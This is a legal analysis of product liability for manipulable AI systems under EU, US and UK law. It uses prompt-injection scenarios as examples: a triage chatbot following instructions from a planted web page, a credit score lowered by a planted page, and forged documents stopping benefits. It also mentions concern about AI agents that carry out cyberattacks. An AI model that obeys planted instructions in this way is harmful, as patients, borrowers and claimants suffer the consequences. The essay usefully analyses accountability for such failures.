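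A first successful claim could also make later ones easier. The recitals let a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and every copy of a software version has the same weakness.

### The state-of-the-art defence

A vendor can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was on the market and within the vendor's control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the vendor knew. If the defect was discoverable, the defence fails even if no one knew how to fix it. Researchers have publicised prompt injection since 2022, so a vendor launching a language model tool now can hardly claim that the weakness was undiscoverable.

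The vendor could define the defect more narrowly, as a particular attack that nobody had imagined. Burton rejected a similar argument in the blood case, holding that once the risk was known, a producer could not rely on the defence merely because nobody could find the virus in an individual bag. The narrow definition would also reward vendors who knew their products were generally weak but never looked for the specific weaknesses.

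The defence is more realistic when researchers find an entirely new kind of weakness, perhaps in a model that reads scans. Even then, it becomes harder to use once the research is published, because a vendor that still controls its product has to keep up with new research. In 1997 an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer might not be able to find. A working attack posted on a public code-sharing site is much easier to find.

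Member states can restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A Finnish patient could therefore win even if the attack had been undiscoverable.

### Refused borrowers and displaced applicants

The Directive provides compensation only to individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. The recitals state that pure economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

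A borrower whose score fell from 700 to 500 because of a planted web page might argue that the page corrupted their data. This will almost certainly fail, because the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and lenders use credit scores only for those purposes. A displaced job applicant has the further problem that defectiveness depends on safety, not fitness for use, and a CV screener isn't unsafe because it puts the wrong person first.

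Benefits claimants have a slightly better chance. If a forged document stops someone's disability payments and they then develop diagnosed depression, they have suffered a kind of damage the Directive covers, and could in principle recover income lost through the illness. But they would first have to convince a court that the public expects benefits software to protect claimants' health.

### Whether software is a product in the United States

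American product liability is mostly state law, and whether software counts as a product is still disputed. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that software is not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

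In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the claim. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" in it. The horseradish case suggests a similar distinction. A patient should therefore base a claim on the chatbot's design, which let it follow instructions from a web page, and not on the medical opinion it expressed.

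Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The mother alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model technology and taken a substantial part in integrating it into the app. A company that only sells standard access to its model would have a better defence, because it does not help design each customer's product.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents the ruling as part of a trend, which began with lawsuits over social media, of courts looking at how software functions and how it was designed. But in three cases about a mass shooting, OpenAI was still arguing in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

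A 2020 ruling is less favorable to people harmed by scoring systems. A woman sued over New Jersey's risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial after a man released under it allegedly murdered her son. The Third Circuit held that the assessment was not a product under state law, partly because it provided information and recommendations. A vendor of a triage score could make the same argument, although the New Jersey tool was not a commercial product.

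### A reasonable alternative design

Many American states require proof of a reasonable alternative design. Under the third Restatement, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with such an alternative, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. This test is close to negligence, because courts compare the costs and benefits of different designs.

The alternative design test suits manipulable systems fairly well because the alternative only has to be safer, not perfect. Suppose the patient's expert builds a version of the chatbot that reads only 200 approved medical sites. The original follows planted instructions in 60 of 100 trials, and the new version does so in one. If the new version answers nearly as many questions at a similar cost, the patient has a strong case. The vendor does not rebut that case by arguing that no model can resist every injection.

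States differ in what they require. In California, once a patient shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In 2015, Florida's supreme court declined to require proof of an alternative design. The third Restatement waives that requirement for products that are extremely dangerous and of very little use, but courts rarely apply this exception, and a triage chatbot is plainly useful.

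American courts usually treat hospitals as service providers, so this claim would normally be against the vendor. If the chatbot went through the FDA's most demanding approval process, federal law would block most such claims. Strict liability generally covers only injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so financial losses are no easier to recover than in the EU.

### The AI LEAD Act

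US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025 to settle by statute whether AI is a product. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the Act would let individuals and government lawyers sue over AI systems under federal law within four years, even for harm that occurred before the Act. The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines AI systems to include tools that make or facilitate predictions and recommendations, which is broad enough to cover triage software.

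Developers could be liable for careless design, poor warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A hospital that used a chatbot as the vendor intended would therefore be largely safe from liability under the bill.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as only introduced. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In the autumn several senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*), but their main concern was AI agents that carry out cyberattacks.

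### The UK's 1987 Act

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the EU's old directive and remains in force after Brexit. It covers "goods", which include the software inside a physical device but probably not a chatbot that a hospital uses over the internet. A patient injured because of such a chatbot might therefore have to rely on negligence in London but not in Berlin. In 2025 the Law Commission began reviewing the Act, including its treatment of digital products and AI.

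Northern Ireland is an exception. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the new Directive by the same deadline as the member states, because some EU product rules still apply there. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a much stronger claim against the same vendor than a patient in London.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. These rules could have helped a displaced job applicant who had a claim under national law but could not prove what happened inside the screener.

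The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act provides none to a displaced applicant.

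The case for new rules was not entirely convincing either. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and said the manufacturer should pay. Directive 2024/2853 already requires this for injuries. The withdrawn proposal dealt with proof and left each country to decide which losses to compensate. If the Commission revived it unchanged, a job applicant would still need a national law that allows compensation for lost salary.
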